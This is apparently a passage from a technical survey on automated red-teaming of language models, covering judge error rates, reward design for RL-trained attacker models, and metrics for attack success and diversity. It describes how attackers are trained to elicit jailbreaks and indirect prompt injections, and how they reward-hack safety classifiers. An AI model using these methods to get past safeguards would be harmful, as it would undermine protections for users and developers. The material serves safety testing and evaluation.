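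A judge's published error rates may not hold for a new attacker. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested the HarmBench classifier on 100 replies. The classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. In a test by Wan and colleagues, it missed 44% of the harmful replies and flagged under 1% of the harmless ones. Style alone can also change the error rate. When Eiras and colleagues used a model to rewrite their replies as stories, the classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, although human annotators gave the rewritten replies the same labels as before.

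*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and reports accuracy only slightly better than chance. People labelled only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals, so the result understates how accurate judges are overall. But attackers are rewarded for the kind of reply that was labelled, so the low accuracy is still a concern for training.

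Ready-made scanning tools have the same weakness. Most of the default judges in Garak, a popular scanner, match patterns in the text. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge the same replies again, and it disagreed with the default judges on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that using a Garak detector directly as the reward for an attacker with a single goal typically led to simpler attacks and more reward hacking.

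One alternative is to write a separate criterion for each goal. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that OpenAI published in 2024, pairs each instruction to the attacker with its own rule-based reward. If the goal is to obtain a particular kind of forbidden advice, a reply that is merely rude earns nothing from that rule. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o with explicit criteria and a yes/no answer was the judge closest to the human labels.

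### Building a judge from scratch

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, object to starting with a ready-made judge at all. If a classifier can already recognise the failures, a developer could use it to filter the target's replies, and red-teaming would add little. This is a good argument against rediscovering known failures, though a developer may still want the inputs in order to fix the model itself. Their method has three steps:

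1. Explore. Sample many of the target's outputs, group similar ones together, and draw equally from each group to get a varied set.
2. Establish. Have people read and label the set, then train a classifier on the labels.
3. Exploit. Train an attacker using the classifier's score as the reward, plus a bonus for variety.

"Explore, Establish, Exploit" looked for false statements by GPT-3, using GPT-2 Large as the attacker. The researchers changed their definition of failure after reading GPT-3's outputs. Many statements were opinions, or too vague or obscure to call true or false, so they added a third label, "neither". People then labelled 20,000 statements twice each. They rated 60% true by common knowledge, 22% false and 18% neither, and the two labels for a statement matched only 60.5% of the time.

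For comparison, they trained a second judge on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims.

| Judge's training data | Marked false before the attack | Marked false after | What the attacker elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled GPT-3 statements | 30% | 74% | Text on themes common in political misinformation |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text that made no true or false claims |

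The attacker trained against the CREAK judge scored higher but was useless. That judge had only two labels, so it had to label even text that made no claim as true or false. The lack of a third label doesn't fully explain the failure, because a judge trained on three-way labels from ChatGPT was just as easy to exploit.

The evidence for the home-made judge is weaker than the comparison suggests. In validation it recognised only 44% of the false statements, and many of the elicited passages that Casper and colleagues print are too garbled to be clearly false. The attacker settled on politics, a subject almost absent from the judge's training data. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had generalised, but the attacker could equally have found a flaw in it. The variety bonus also mattered, since without it 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

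This approach still requires human labels, but people judge the target's responses, which are plentiful, and don't have to write attacks.

### When the target almost never fails

As the target becomes better trained, the attacker has fewer successes to learn from. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of the direct prompt injections written by OpenAI's attacker, which are texts designed to override a model's proper instructions. At that rate, only 0.8% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, and an untrained attacker would succeed even less often.

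Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the general formula. If an attacker's chance of success on a given task is s, the share of groups of K attempts that contain both a success and a failure is the average over tasks of

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

If the attacker's success rate s is zero, increasing the group size doesn't help. When a small attacker was trained directly against two recent OpenAI models, its success rate stayed at 0%, even with a method designed for rare successes.

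The attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gets −0.2 for a badly formatted answer, 0 for a well-formatted attack that fails and 1 for one that succeeds. If no attack succeeds, the attacker can learn only the format from this reward. A judge that returns a probability may not fix this. If the target refuses every time, the scores might range from 0.001 to 0.003, and GRPO would amplify those differences even though they are probably noise.

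*Auto-RT* (2025) describes reward shaping, which adds information about the task to a sparse reward. Each added term risks giving the attacker something else to exploit. Yin and colleagues instead keep the reward and change the target, starting with models that the attacker can sometimes beat and moving to stronger ones. LADDER applies the same idea with easier integrals. The attacker must occasionally beat each new target from the start, or learning stops again.

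Perez and colleagues treat a test that finds no failures as evidence of low risk on the kind of input tested. If half a million independent questions produced no failures, the true failure rate for such questions would be below about 0.0006%, with 95% confidence. This bound would not cover other inputs, including those a better-trained attacker might find. The two models that had resisted every attempt when the attacker trained directly against them failed often once the same attacker had practised on easier targets.

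## Measuring attack success and diversity

A trained attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks that all exploit the same weakness. Testers therefore need to know how often the attacks work and how different they are from one another. Testers can compute each figure in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

### Success on the first try and within k tries

First-try success and success within k are pass@1 and pass@k applied to attacks: the share of test requests for which one attack works, or at least one of up to k. If every attempt has the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success is

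1 − (1 − p)^k

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time, although no single attack has become better.

First-try success ignores that real attackers can keep trying. Success within k attempts stops distinguishing between attackers when k is large enough that they all reach 100%. It also depends on how success is spread across requests. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on average. If it always works on two requests out of ten and never on the rest, success within 50 attempts is still 20%. If it works 20% of the time on every request, success within 50 attempts is almost 100%.

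*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in replies sampled from two Llama 2 models at different temperatures. The success rate on the first try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The success rate within 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

### Variety in wording and in meaning

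BLEU measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU, which *Texygen* (2018) introduced, compares each text x in a collection S with all the others and averages the results:

self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ BLEU(x, S without x)

A lower self-BLEU score means more variety. The score depends heavily on the maximum length of the word sequences being matched. One model in *Texygen* scored 0.916 with sequences of up to two words and 0.408 with sequences of up to five. Larger collections also score higher, because each text has more chances to match another. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the usual remedy of comparing samples of equal size. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes that some researchers found self-BLEU poor at detecting collapse.

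Mean cosine distance is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between vectors u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

This is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaging it over all pairs gives the diversity of the set.

The two measures can rank the same sets in opposite orders. Suppose a tester is looking for mistakes in a general-purpose chatbot:

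| Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|
| When does the next train leave? | When does the next train leave? |
| What is the departure time of the following service? | When does the next exam start? |
| How soon can I catch another one from this platform? | When does the next election happen? |

The three questions in Set 1 have the same meaning, so if the chatbot got them all wrong, the tester would probably have found only one fault. The set still looks highly varied by wording, because no two questions share a pair of consecutive words. In Set 2, the questions are about unrelated subjects, even though three of the five word pairs in each question recur in the others. A good embedding model should rate Set 2 as more diverse.

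Embedding-based measures can also miss repetition, because attacks that all use the same trick may look diverse when their subjects differ. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* removes from each embedding the directions that describe the attack's goal, leaving what it calls "style". In the paper's prompt-injection experiment, one form of training reduced ordinary diversity only from 0.23 to 0.20, but reduced style diversity from 0.78 to 0.50. An attacker could also raise its diversity score just by adding arbitrary text, so the researchers penalised length.

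### Named categories and other targets

Testers can also sort successful attacks into named categories, such as the kind of harm or the tactic, and see how many they have covered. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for red-teaming AI agents, reports two figures for each set of categories. If a share pᵢ of the successes falls in category i, out of K categories, they are

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ / log K

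The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories. Suppose there are ten categories and 100 successes, with 91 in one category and one in each of the others. Simple coverage is 100%, but the Gini–Simpson index is only 0.17. If the successes are instead split evenly between two categories, the index is 0.5, which may look respectable, but normalised entropy is only 0.30 because eight categories are empty. Neither the index nor normalised entropy can detect kinds of failure missing from the list of categories.

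Transfer is the share of successful attacks that also work on another target. It helps show whether an attacker has found a common weakness or a quirk of one model, but it is a poor measure of variety, since a single trick may work everywhere. An attack with low transfer may still be useful. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how vulnerable different models were to each of 50 human-written attacks. The correlation was 0.69 between identically trained models and 0.50 between models that shared only a training recipe, so even identical training leaves models with partly different weak points.

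### Reading success and diversity together

An attacker can easily maximise success alone by repeating one good attack, or diversity alone by asking random questions that rarely succeed. The table therefore shows both measures for six attackers that OpenAI's researchers tested on GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. The last two attackers made several attempts in a row and earned rewards for making each attempt different from the one before.

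| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| With a novelty ("curiosity") reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| With a criterion and an example for each goal | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Several attempts, rewarded for diversity | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, rewarded for style diversity | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

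An attacker is on the frontier of success and diversity if no other attacker is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The curiosity attacker is not on the frontier because the one below it in the table is both more diverse and more successful. Moving along the frontier means giving up some success for diversity, or the reverse, and the right point depends on the purpose. A developer looking for unknown failures should accept a lower success rate than one checking whether a known failure is gone.

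The choice of diversity measure changes which attackers are on the frontier. The last attacker is slightly worse than the one above it on both success and ordinary diversity, but both are on the frontier when style diversity is used instead. The results are averages of three runs, and the curiosity attacker's success rate varied by 42 points either way, so small gaps mean little. The researchers also read the attacks and found those from the curiosity attacker "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite its diversity score.

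More recent attacks also split between high success and high diversity. *OpenRT* (2026) compares many methods and reports that Mousetrap succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity of only 0.17, while TreeAttack, which it places in a high-diversity group, succeeded 11% of the time.

Diversity should be computed only among successful attacks, because failed attacks may be varied without revealing anything about the target's weaknesses. The OpenAI study used all attacks, so its score of 0.24 for prompting describes a set in which 99% failed. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) kept only attacks whose replies scored above a toxicity threshold, then averaged diversity over 100 random subsets of 100 attacks each. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* also compares only successful attacks. However, an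 untrained attacker may have too few successes to measure, which leaves no baseline.

### How diversity changes during training

Tava tracked both measures through three training runs. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, and the target, Phi-4-mini, was trained alongside it as a defender. Each of the 12 rounds contained two attacker updates and one defender update. In each attacker update, the model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and GRPO trained it with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, with no bonus for variety. The defender then learned to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had given, and to keep answering harmless requests.

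After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it had not trained on. Tava tested these against the original defender, so that improvements in the defender could not hide the attacker's progress. The diversity measure compares attacks on the same request:

retention ratio = Σ d(after training) / Σ d(before training)

Here d is the mean cosine distance between the attacks for one request, and both sums run over the same requests. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 before training to 0.137 after the last update. The ratio is 0.137 / 0.228 = 0.60, so the attacker lost 40% of its spread. Another set of attacks from the same attacker gave 0.61, which is the figure in the table below.

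Tava decided in advance to count diversity as reduced if the whole 95% confidence interval for the retention ratio was below 0.75 and first-try success had risen by at least ten points. There were also limits on invalid attacks and on the defender's refusals of harmless requests. Each cell gives the retention ratio, then first-try success.

| Attacker updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
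| 0 | 1.00, 4% | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 0% |
| 8 | 1.08, 42% | 0.84, 4% | 0.79, 35% |
| 16 | 0.67, 92% | 0.77, 38% | 0.79, 58% |
| 24 | 0.63, 85% | 0.61, 58% | 0.63, 77% |

By the last update, all three runs met the criterion, and success had risen by 81, 58 and 77 points. No run had met it at an earlier check, although the first run missed it after 16 updates only because its interval reached 0.754. Final success within eight tries was 100% in every run, so only first-try success still distinguished the attackers.

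The ratio didn't fall steadily. It rose to 1.41 after one update in the first run and to 1.66 after two in the second. Someone who checked the second run only at that point would have concluded that training had increased variety by two thirds. The first run stayed above 1 for eight updates, and later rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. A single check can therefore mislead in either direction. It is safer to measure after every update and wait for several low readings in a row. By Tava's rule, which requires three consecutive checks with the whole interval below 0.75, the clear decline began only at updates 22, 22 and 20.

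Part of the decline reflects longer attacks. In the first and third runs, attacks roughly doubled in length, and longer texts had closer embeddings even before training. When Tava compared pairs of similar length, the final ratios were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The intervals were still entirely below 1, but all extended above 0.75. The attacks narrowed less on this measure, and it is less certain that they lost a quarter of their spread.

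The retention ratio also doesn't capture differences in tactics. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven families. The first and third runs both ended with a ratio of 0.63, but at the last update 79% of the first run's successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, while the largest family in the third run had only 32%. Counting the families would have been misleading too. The untrained attackers' 20 successes fell into three families and the 5,616 successes from the last three updates fell into at least six, mainly because there were many more successes.

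The study has several limits:

- There were only three random seeds, and all of them shared the same 26 requests. Tava never scored the separate test sets.
- One embedding model measured the spread and also assigned the tactic families, so the two results aren't independent.
- Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, after seeing intervals below 0.75 in every run. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the final intervals look more certain than they are.
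- There was only one training condition. Without a run against a fixed defender, nobody can tell whether training the two models together contributed to the narrowing.
- The ratio covers all valid attacks, not just successful ones. With so few successes at the start, a ratio based on successes alone would have been very unreliable.

The consistent final results are still good evidence that this attacker produced less varied attacks as it became more successful. They don't show how large a drop in variety to expect from other models or training methods.

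### How judge errors distort the numbers

The judge's mistakes affect both the success rate and any diversity score computed among attacks the judge labelled successful. For example, Hong and colleagues' judge assigned a 94% probability of being toxic to a polite but confused reply about becoming a doctor.

The effect on the success rate follows a simple formula, which Chouldechova and colleagues give. If the true rate is α, and the judge catches a share t of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the expected reported rate is

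t · α + f · (1 − α)

In their example, two targets both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the first target's replies, and t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the second's.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured such errors for the HarmBench classifier, which was also Tava's judge. On 596 replies with human labels, the classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful ones, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision.

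The correction can fail when harmful replies are rarer than in the labelled sample. Gao's results imply that f is about 0.16. If the true success rate were 2%, the reported rate would be about 17.6%, and multiplying by 0.835 would lower it only to 14.7%. In Tava's experiment, the same classifier flagged 20 of the 624 replies to the untrained attackers, so f can't have been much above 3% there. The only reliable approach is to label a sample of replies from the experiment being measured.

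Published estimates of judge accuracy differ widely. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six common judges on 400 labelled replies. The best, JADES, agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time, and the HarmBench classifier did so 88.3% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported near-chance accuracy. The lack of obvious refusals in its data doesn't fully explain that result, because Mu's second dataset also had none and JADES scored 95.2% on it. However, only 73 of the 330 replies in that second dataset were successful attacks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have scored 78%. Another judge's score of 85.5% is much less impressive against that baseline, and only 65% of the replies it flagged as successful attacks really were.

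Judge error distorts a comparison most when it differs between the attacks or conditions being compared. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate fell to last place after correction. It had sampled a huge number of replies, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. By contrast, in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a person checked 250 verdicts across four experimental conditions and disagreed with the judge on 20% of them, but using human labels would have changed the success rates by at most about seven percentage points and left the main ordering unchanged.

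### Comparing success rates from different papers

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three small open models. Attacks translated into less common languages had the highest success rate (96.0%) when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but the lowest (2.7%) when a language model checked whether the reply gave specific and convincing help. The target models had often just translated the request back into English.

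The number of attempts matters as much. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 attempts at each request, while GCG scored 31% with one. With 392 attempts, even a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would score 98%. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one method led another by 32 points, but trailed by 50 when both were limited to five replies per request. This change also reduced the first method's separate lines of search from five to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

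A useful control is to send the original request repeatedly without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues did this 50 times per request with a Llama 2 model and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on the same requests with a similar judge, and most had scored below 60%. Some of that 83% may be judge error, because the very high temperature they used tends to produce incoherent text. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unchanged requests 100 times each at an ordinary temperature, the success rate was 100% when measured by refusal phrases, 50% according to the language-model judge and about 42% according to their own informal reading.

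The test requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that a benchmark had listed as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Success rates from two papers are comparable only if the requests, the number of attempts, the target's settings and the definition of success all match, and if the judge makes similar errors on both sets of replies. Few papers give enough detail to check this. Rerunning the older method under the new conditions is usually more reliable, and saving every reply lets others apply a different judge later.

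## Rewarding attacks for being new

Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it no incentive to find a second weakness once it has found one. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the point in the training loop where attacks start to become less varied. In every recorded update, the successful attacks were already less varied than the full set the attacker had written. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure. Each update therefore shifts the attacker towards a narrower set of attacks than the one it sampled from.

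Tava's earlier runs did not show whether training the target alongside the attacker contributed to the narrowing. Training both seems to delay it. After 12 updates, the attacker kept 50% of its original diversity against a fixed target and 89% against one that was also learning. These figures are rough because Tava ran each condition once and diversity can vary widely from one update to the next.

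### Why a KL penalty or more randomness isn't enough

A stronger KL penalty keeps the attacker closer to the reference model, which writes varied attacks that mostly fail. Suppose 1% of them succeed, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. As in the earlier analysis of majority voting, the optimal attacker's odds of success are e^(1/β) times the reference model's, so it succeeds 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 7% at β = 0.5, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. In theory, even the optimal attacker at β = 0.1 keeps all the successful attacks in their original proportions. In practice, training drifts towards a few of them, and a penalty weak enough to allow frequent success is too weak to stop the drift. Hong and colleagues tried several values of β and found that higher values gave more diversity but less success, and that none matched their own method on both.

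Another problem with randomness is that it doesn't take past attacks into account. A generator that chooses evenly among 100 attacks has an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6, and it still has that entropy after a million draws, long after it has stopped finding anything new. When Hong and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, diversity rose but stayed far below the level they reached by rewarding novelty. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being unpredictable, slightly increased the variety in meaning and left the variety in wording unchanged.

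### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

In reinforcement learning for robots and games, "curiosity" means paying an agent for reaching situations it hasn't seen before. Hong and colleagues applied this to attacks. For an attack x and the target's reply y, their attacker maximises the average of

r(y) − β · log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − λ_E · log π(x) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x)

The terms are:

- r(y), the judge's probability that the reply is toxic.
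- The KL penalty, with β = 0.001.
- The entropy bonus, with λ_E = 0.01.
- B₁, novelty in wording: minus the self-BLEU between x and the attacks written so far in training.
- B₂, novelty in meaning: minus the cosine similarity between x and those same attacks. The paper prints a sum over the attacks, but describes the term as bounded, so it is presumably an average.

Both novelty terms have a weight of 1, the same as success. An attack that earns a high reward the first time earns less as the attacker repeats it.

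The entropy bonus nearly cancels the KL penalty. Without the novelty terms, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(x)^(β/(β + λ_E)) · exp( r/(β + λ_E) )

With these weights, the exponent on π_ref is 1/11. If the reference model assigns one text 1,000 times the probability of another and both earn the same reward, the trained attacker should generate it only about 1.9 times as often. The reference model therefore does very little to keep the attacker's text natural, so Hong and colleagues had good reason to add a separate penalty on gibberish in their experiments with instructions.

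The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, trained with PPO three times for each method. In one experiment, the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another GPT-2 continued the text. In another, it read three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth for one of two instruction-following models, GPT2-alpaca or Dolly-v2-7B. The baselines were zero-shot and few-shot prompting, reinforcement learning with only the success reward and KL penalty, and a version that also rewarded variety in the target's replies.

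On film reviews, the three reinforcement-learned attackers succeeded about equally often, but the curiosity-driven one wrote far more varied attacks by both measures. On instructions, it also succeeded more often than the baselines. Hong and colleagues suggest that searching widely helped because these targets were harder to attack successfully. Rewarding variety in the replies instead of novelty in the attacks worked less well, because the attacker could get different replies by repeating almost the same question.

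These results cover every attack written during training, 100,000 in the first experiment and 40,000 in the second. That is a sensible way to judge a method meant to produce a collection of attacks, but it gives little evidence of how varied the finished attacker's attacks are.

The curious attacker found 196 prompts that led LLaMA2-7b-chat to give replies the classifier marked as toxic, although the model had produced no toxic replies in its developers' own test. All four examples in the main text are polite, confused answers to harmless questions, so many of the 196 may be the classifier's mistakes. The researchers also had 16 people try a total of 100 prompts, none of which worked, and took this as a sign that the automatic method finds what people miss. If the attacker wrote 40,000 prompts, as in the other instruction experiments, its success rate was about 0.5%, and people with the same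 success rate would have had a 61% chance of finding nothing in 100 tries.

### Success as a threshold

Curiosity-driven training still rewards the attacker for making a toxic reply slightly more toxic. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that a tester has little reason to prefer a reply that the classifier scores at 0.96 to one it scores at 0.83, and that pursuing the higher score takes effort away from finding varied attacks. They instead maximise novelty and require only that the average toxicity score reach a threshold, such as 0.7. An adjustable multiplier on the toxicity term enforces this requirement, as in the constrained rewards described earlier. They constrain gibberish in the same way.

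Zhao and colleagues also changed how they measure novelty in meaning, because an average over the whole history changes less with each new attack as the history grows. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 attacks and then finds an outlier with a similarity of 0 to all of them. If it writes that outlier 100 more times, the average similarity rises only to about 0.01, so the attacker loses almost no reward by repeating itself. In general, they show that repeating the latest attack after t attacks lowers the novelty reward by at most about 2/(t + 1).

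The replacement compares each attack with only the 16 most similar earlier ones. Once the attacker has produced 16 copies of the outlier, another copy is compared only with those, so the average similarity is 1 and the reward is as low as it can be. The attacker then has to try a different attack to earn more.

They compared the methods at similar success rates, with GPT2-alpaca as both the attacker's starting point and the target. For the curiosity method, they lowered the weight on success to reach the lower rates. Higher numbers mean more variety in every column after the first. The Vendi score estimates how many completely different texts would give the same variety in meaning. Here it appears to be divided by the 1,000 sampled attacks, so 0.110 would correspond to about 110 completely different attacks.

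| Method | Success | Wording | Meaning | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success and KL penalty only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
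| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT produces more varied attacks at each level, though the average differences in variety of meaning are small compared with the variation between runs. Its success rate is also close to the threshold each time, so a tester can choose the rate in advance.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the threshold rather than the neighbours. With a threshold of 0.7 but novelty measured against the whole history, the Vendi score was 0.117, close to the full method's 0.123 and well above curiosity's 0.084. Adding the neighbours to curiosity without a threshold gave 0.102 at a success rate of 48%, between curiosity's 0.083 and the full method's 0.128. Stagnation may be less harmful than the derivation suggests because it doesn't affect the wording term. BLEU compares each phrase with its best match anywhere in the history, so an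 exact repeat scores badly however long the history is.

The threshold also reduced reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a classifier not used in training. The success rate of the attacker trained on success alone fell sharply, and DiveR-CT kept more of its successes than the curiosity method did at every level. An attacker that raises its score from 0.9 to 0.99 is probably exploiting quirks of the classifier more than eliciting greater harm.

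Curiosity's success rate dropped steeply against two safety-trained Llama models. Its reward weights are fixed, so when toxic responses become hard to elicit, the attacker can still get reward from novelty alone. DiveR-CT's multiplier increases the weight on success while attacks fall short of the threshold, and the method beat curiosity on both success rate and diversity. The threshold has to be reachable, because if the target model almost never fails, the multiplier will climb to its cap while the attacker still has no successes to learn from.

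### A separate criterion for each goal

Neither of these methods lets a tester choose which failures to look for. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's researchers first use a language model to produce a large and varied list of goals, then use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives. Ordinary prompting is enough to generate the goals because they don't need to come with working attacks.

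Each goal has its own criterion, a yes/no question that a language model answers about the target's reply. If the goal is to make the target recommend daily exercise when nobody asked, the question is whether the reply urges daily exercise. The researchers made some of these pairs by giving a model a few examples and asking for 200 more, and others by having a model turn human red-teamers' attempts into goals and criteria.

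The attacker sees the goal and a simple example attack, makes an attempt, learns whether it worked, and then tries again with its earlier attempts in view. It made five attempts per goal in training and ten in testing. The reward for each attempt is a product of four factors:

- Success. This is the probability that the judge answers yes to the criterion. For unsafe content, it is the average of that probability and the score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier.
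- Closeness to the example attack, for the first attempt only. The examples differ from goal to goal, so staying near them keeps the attacks apart. A sigmoid centred on a similarity of 0.75 sets the factor, which is about 0.73 at a similarity of 0.85 and 0.27 at 0.65.
- Difference from earlier attempts at the same goal, for later attempts only. What counts is the most similar earlier attempt.
- Brevity. This factor falls from 1 to 0.5 as attacks get longer.

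The floor of 0.5 on brevity avoids the near-zero factors that make a product hard to train on.

### Measuring difference in style

Attempts at the same goal share a subject, and the subject dominates their embeddings. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding represents the goal and the other two represent style. Two attempts at (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1) share no style, but their cosine similarity is 16/17, or about 0.94. Removing the first coordinate reduces the similarity to 0.

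Real embeddings have no labelled coordinates, so OpenAI's researchers computed the style measure described earlier by removing the directions spanned by the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch.

*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) supports this step by comparing the embeddings of attacks written for 50 harmful goals using different strategies. Pairs with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing only the goal lowered it to 0.35. A novelty reward based on raw embeddings would therefore mostly reward changes of goal, and would vary little between attacks with the same goal.

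### What OpenAI's attackers achieved

The researchers took models about the size of GPT-3.5 that had no safety training and trained them to attack GPT-4 Turbo. The general judge in the table is the moderation classifier. In the last column, an attack is successful only if the reply met the criterion for that attack's goal.

| Attacker | Diversity | Success, general judge | Success, own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
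| Prompting with one example | 0.24 | 0.01 | not reported |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Criteria and examples, single attempt | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Multi-step | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Multi-step, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

The multi-step attacker looks like a clear improvement when scored by the general judge, but it almost always failed at the specific goals. The researchers explain that satisfying both judges was hard, so the attacker mostly optimized for the moderation classifier rather than the criterion.

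The reward allows this because the success factor, one of four that are multiplied together, is an average of two scores. An attack that fully satisfies the moderation classifier but has nothing to do with its goal still gets 0.5 for success. It would get zero if the two scores were multiplied, which the researchers mention as an option with different learning dynamics. The risk is that an attacker that rarely meets the criterion would then rarely earn any reward.

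The criteria also contributed less to diversity than one would expect from the design. When the researchers kept the criterion but removed the reward for staying close to the example, the attacker behaved much like one trained with plain reinforcement learning. With the examples and no criterion, diversity improved considerably. They ran each of these variants only once.

Their other experiment, on indirect prompt injection, tests the criteria better. In this kind of attack, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or other outside material that the target reads. The same reply may be right for one user and wrong for another, so no general classifier can recognise success, and the criterion was the only judge. Prompting succeeded 2% of the time, the single-attempt attacker 32%, the multi-step attacker 42% and the version with the style reward 35%. The style reward raised style diversity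 from 0.50 to 0.62. Removing the competing judge appears to have mattered more than any refinement of the novelty reward, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

The low score for curiosity should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers tested attackers after training, always choosing the most probable next token, whereas Hong and colleagues had counted everything written during training. An attacker trained with curiosity may try many kinds of attack over thousands of updates and still look repetitive at the end. The OpenAI version also compared each attack only with those in the last ten batches. The average success rate of 0.69, with a spread of 0.42 over three runs, is consistent with two runs that nearly always succeeded and one that nearly always failed.

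*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a 2026 paper from NVIDIA, extends the use of generated criteria. A language model writes a rubric for each goal, along with specific examples and ways of disguising a request, which together gave 36,220 different training prompts. The trained attacker succeeded more often than the untrained model when tested on new goals with detectors not used in training. Attackers can therefore learn to pursue specific goals when the reward doesn't include a general judge that they could learn to satisfy instead.

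### Novelty before success

OpenAI's attacker had to be successful and different at the same time, whereas *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains for novelty first. Its attacker starts from prompts that human red-teamers wrote, and in the first stage it earns a reward only for writing prompts that differ in meaning and wording from the rest of the batch. Another model then paraphrases these prompts, and the most novel versions become the starting points for the second stage.

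In the second stage, the attacker sends each prompt to the target several times and keeps the highest toxicity score among the replies. The reward combines that score with novelty. A KL penalty keeps the attacker close to its first-stage version. Over time, the penalty weakens and the toxicity needed for a high reward increases.

To choose among saved copies, Lee and Lee use the harmonic mean of diversity D and toxicity T:

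2 · D · T / (D + T)

The harmonic mean of D and T is low whenever either is low. If D is 0.9 and T is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5.

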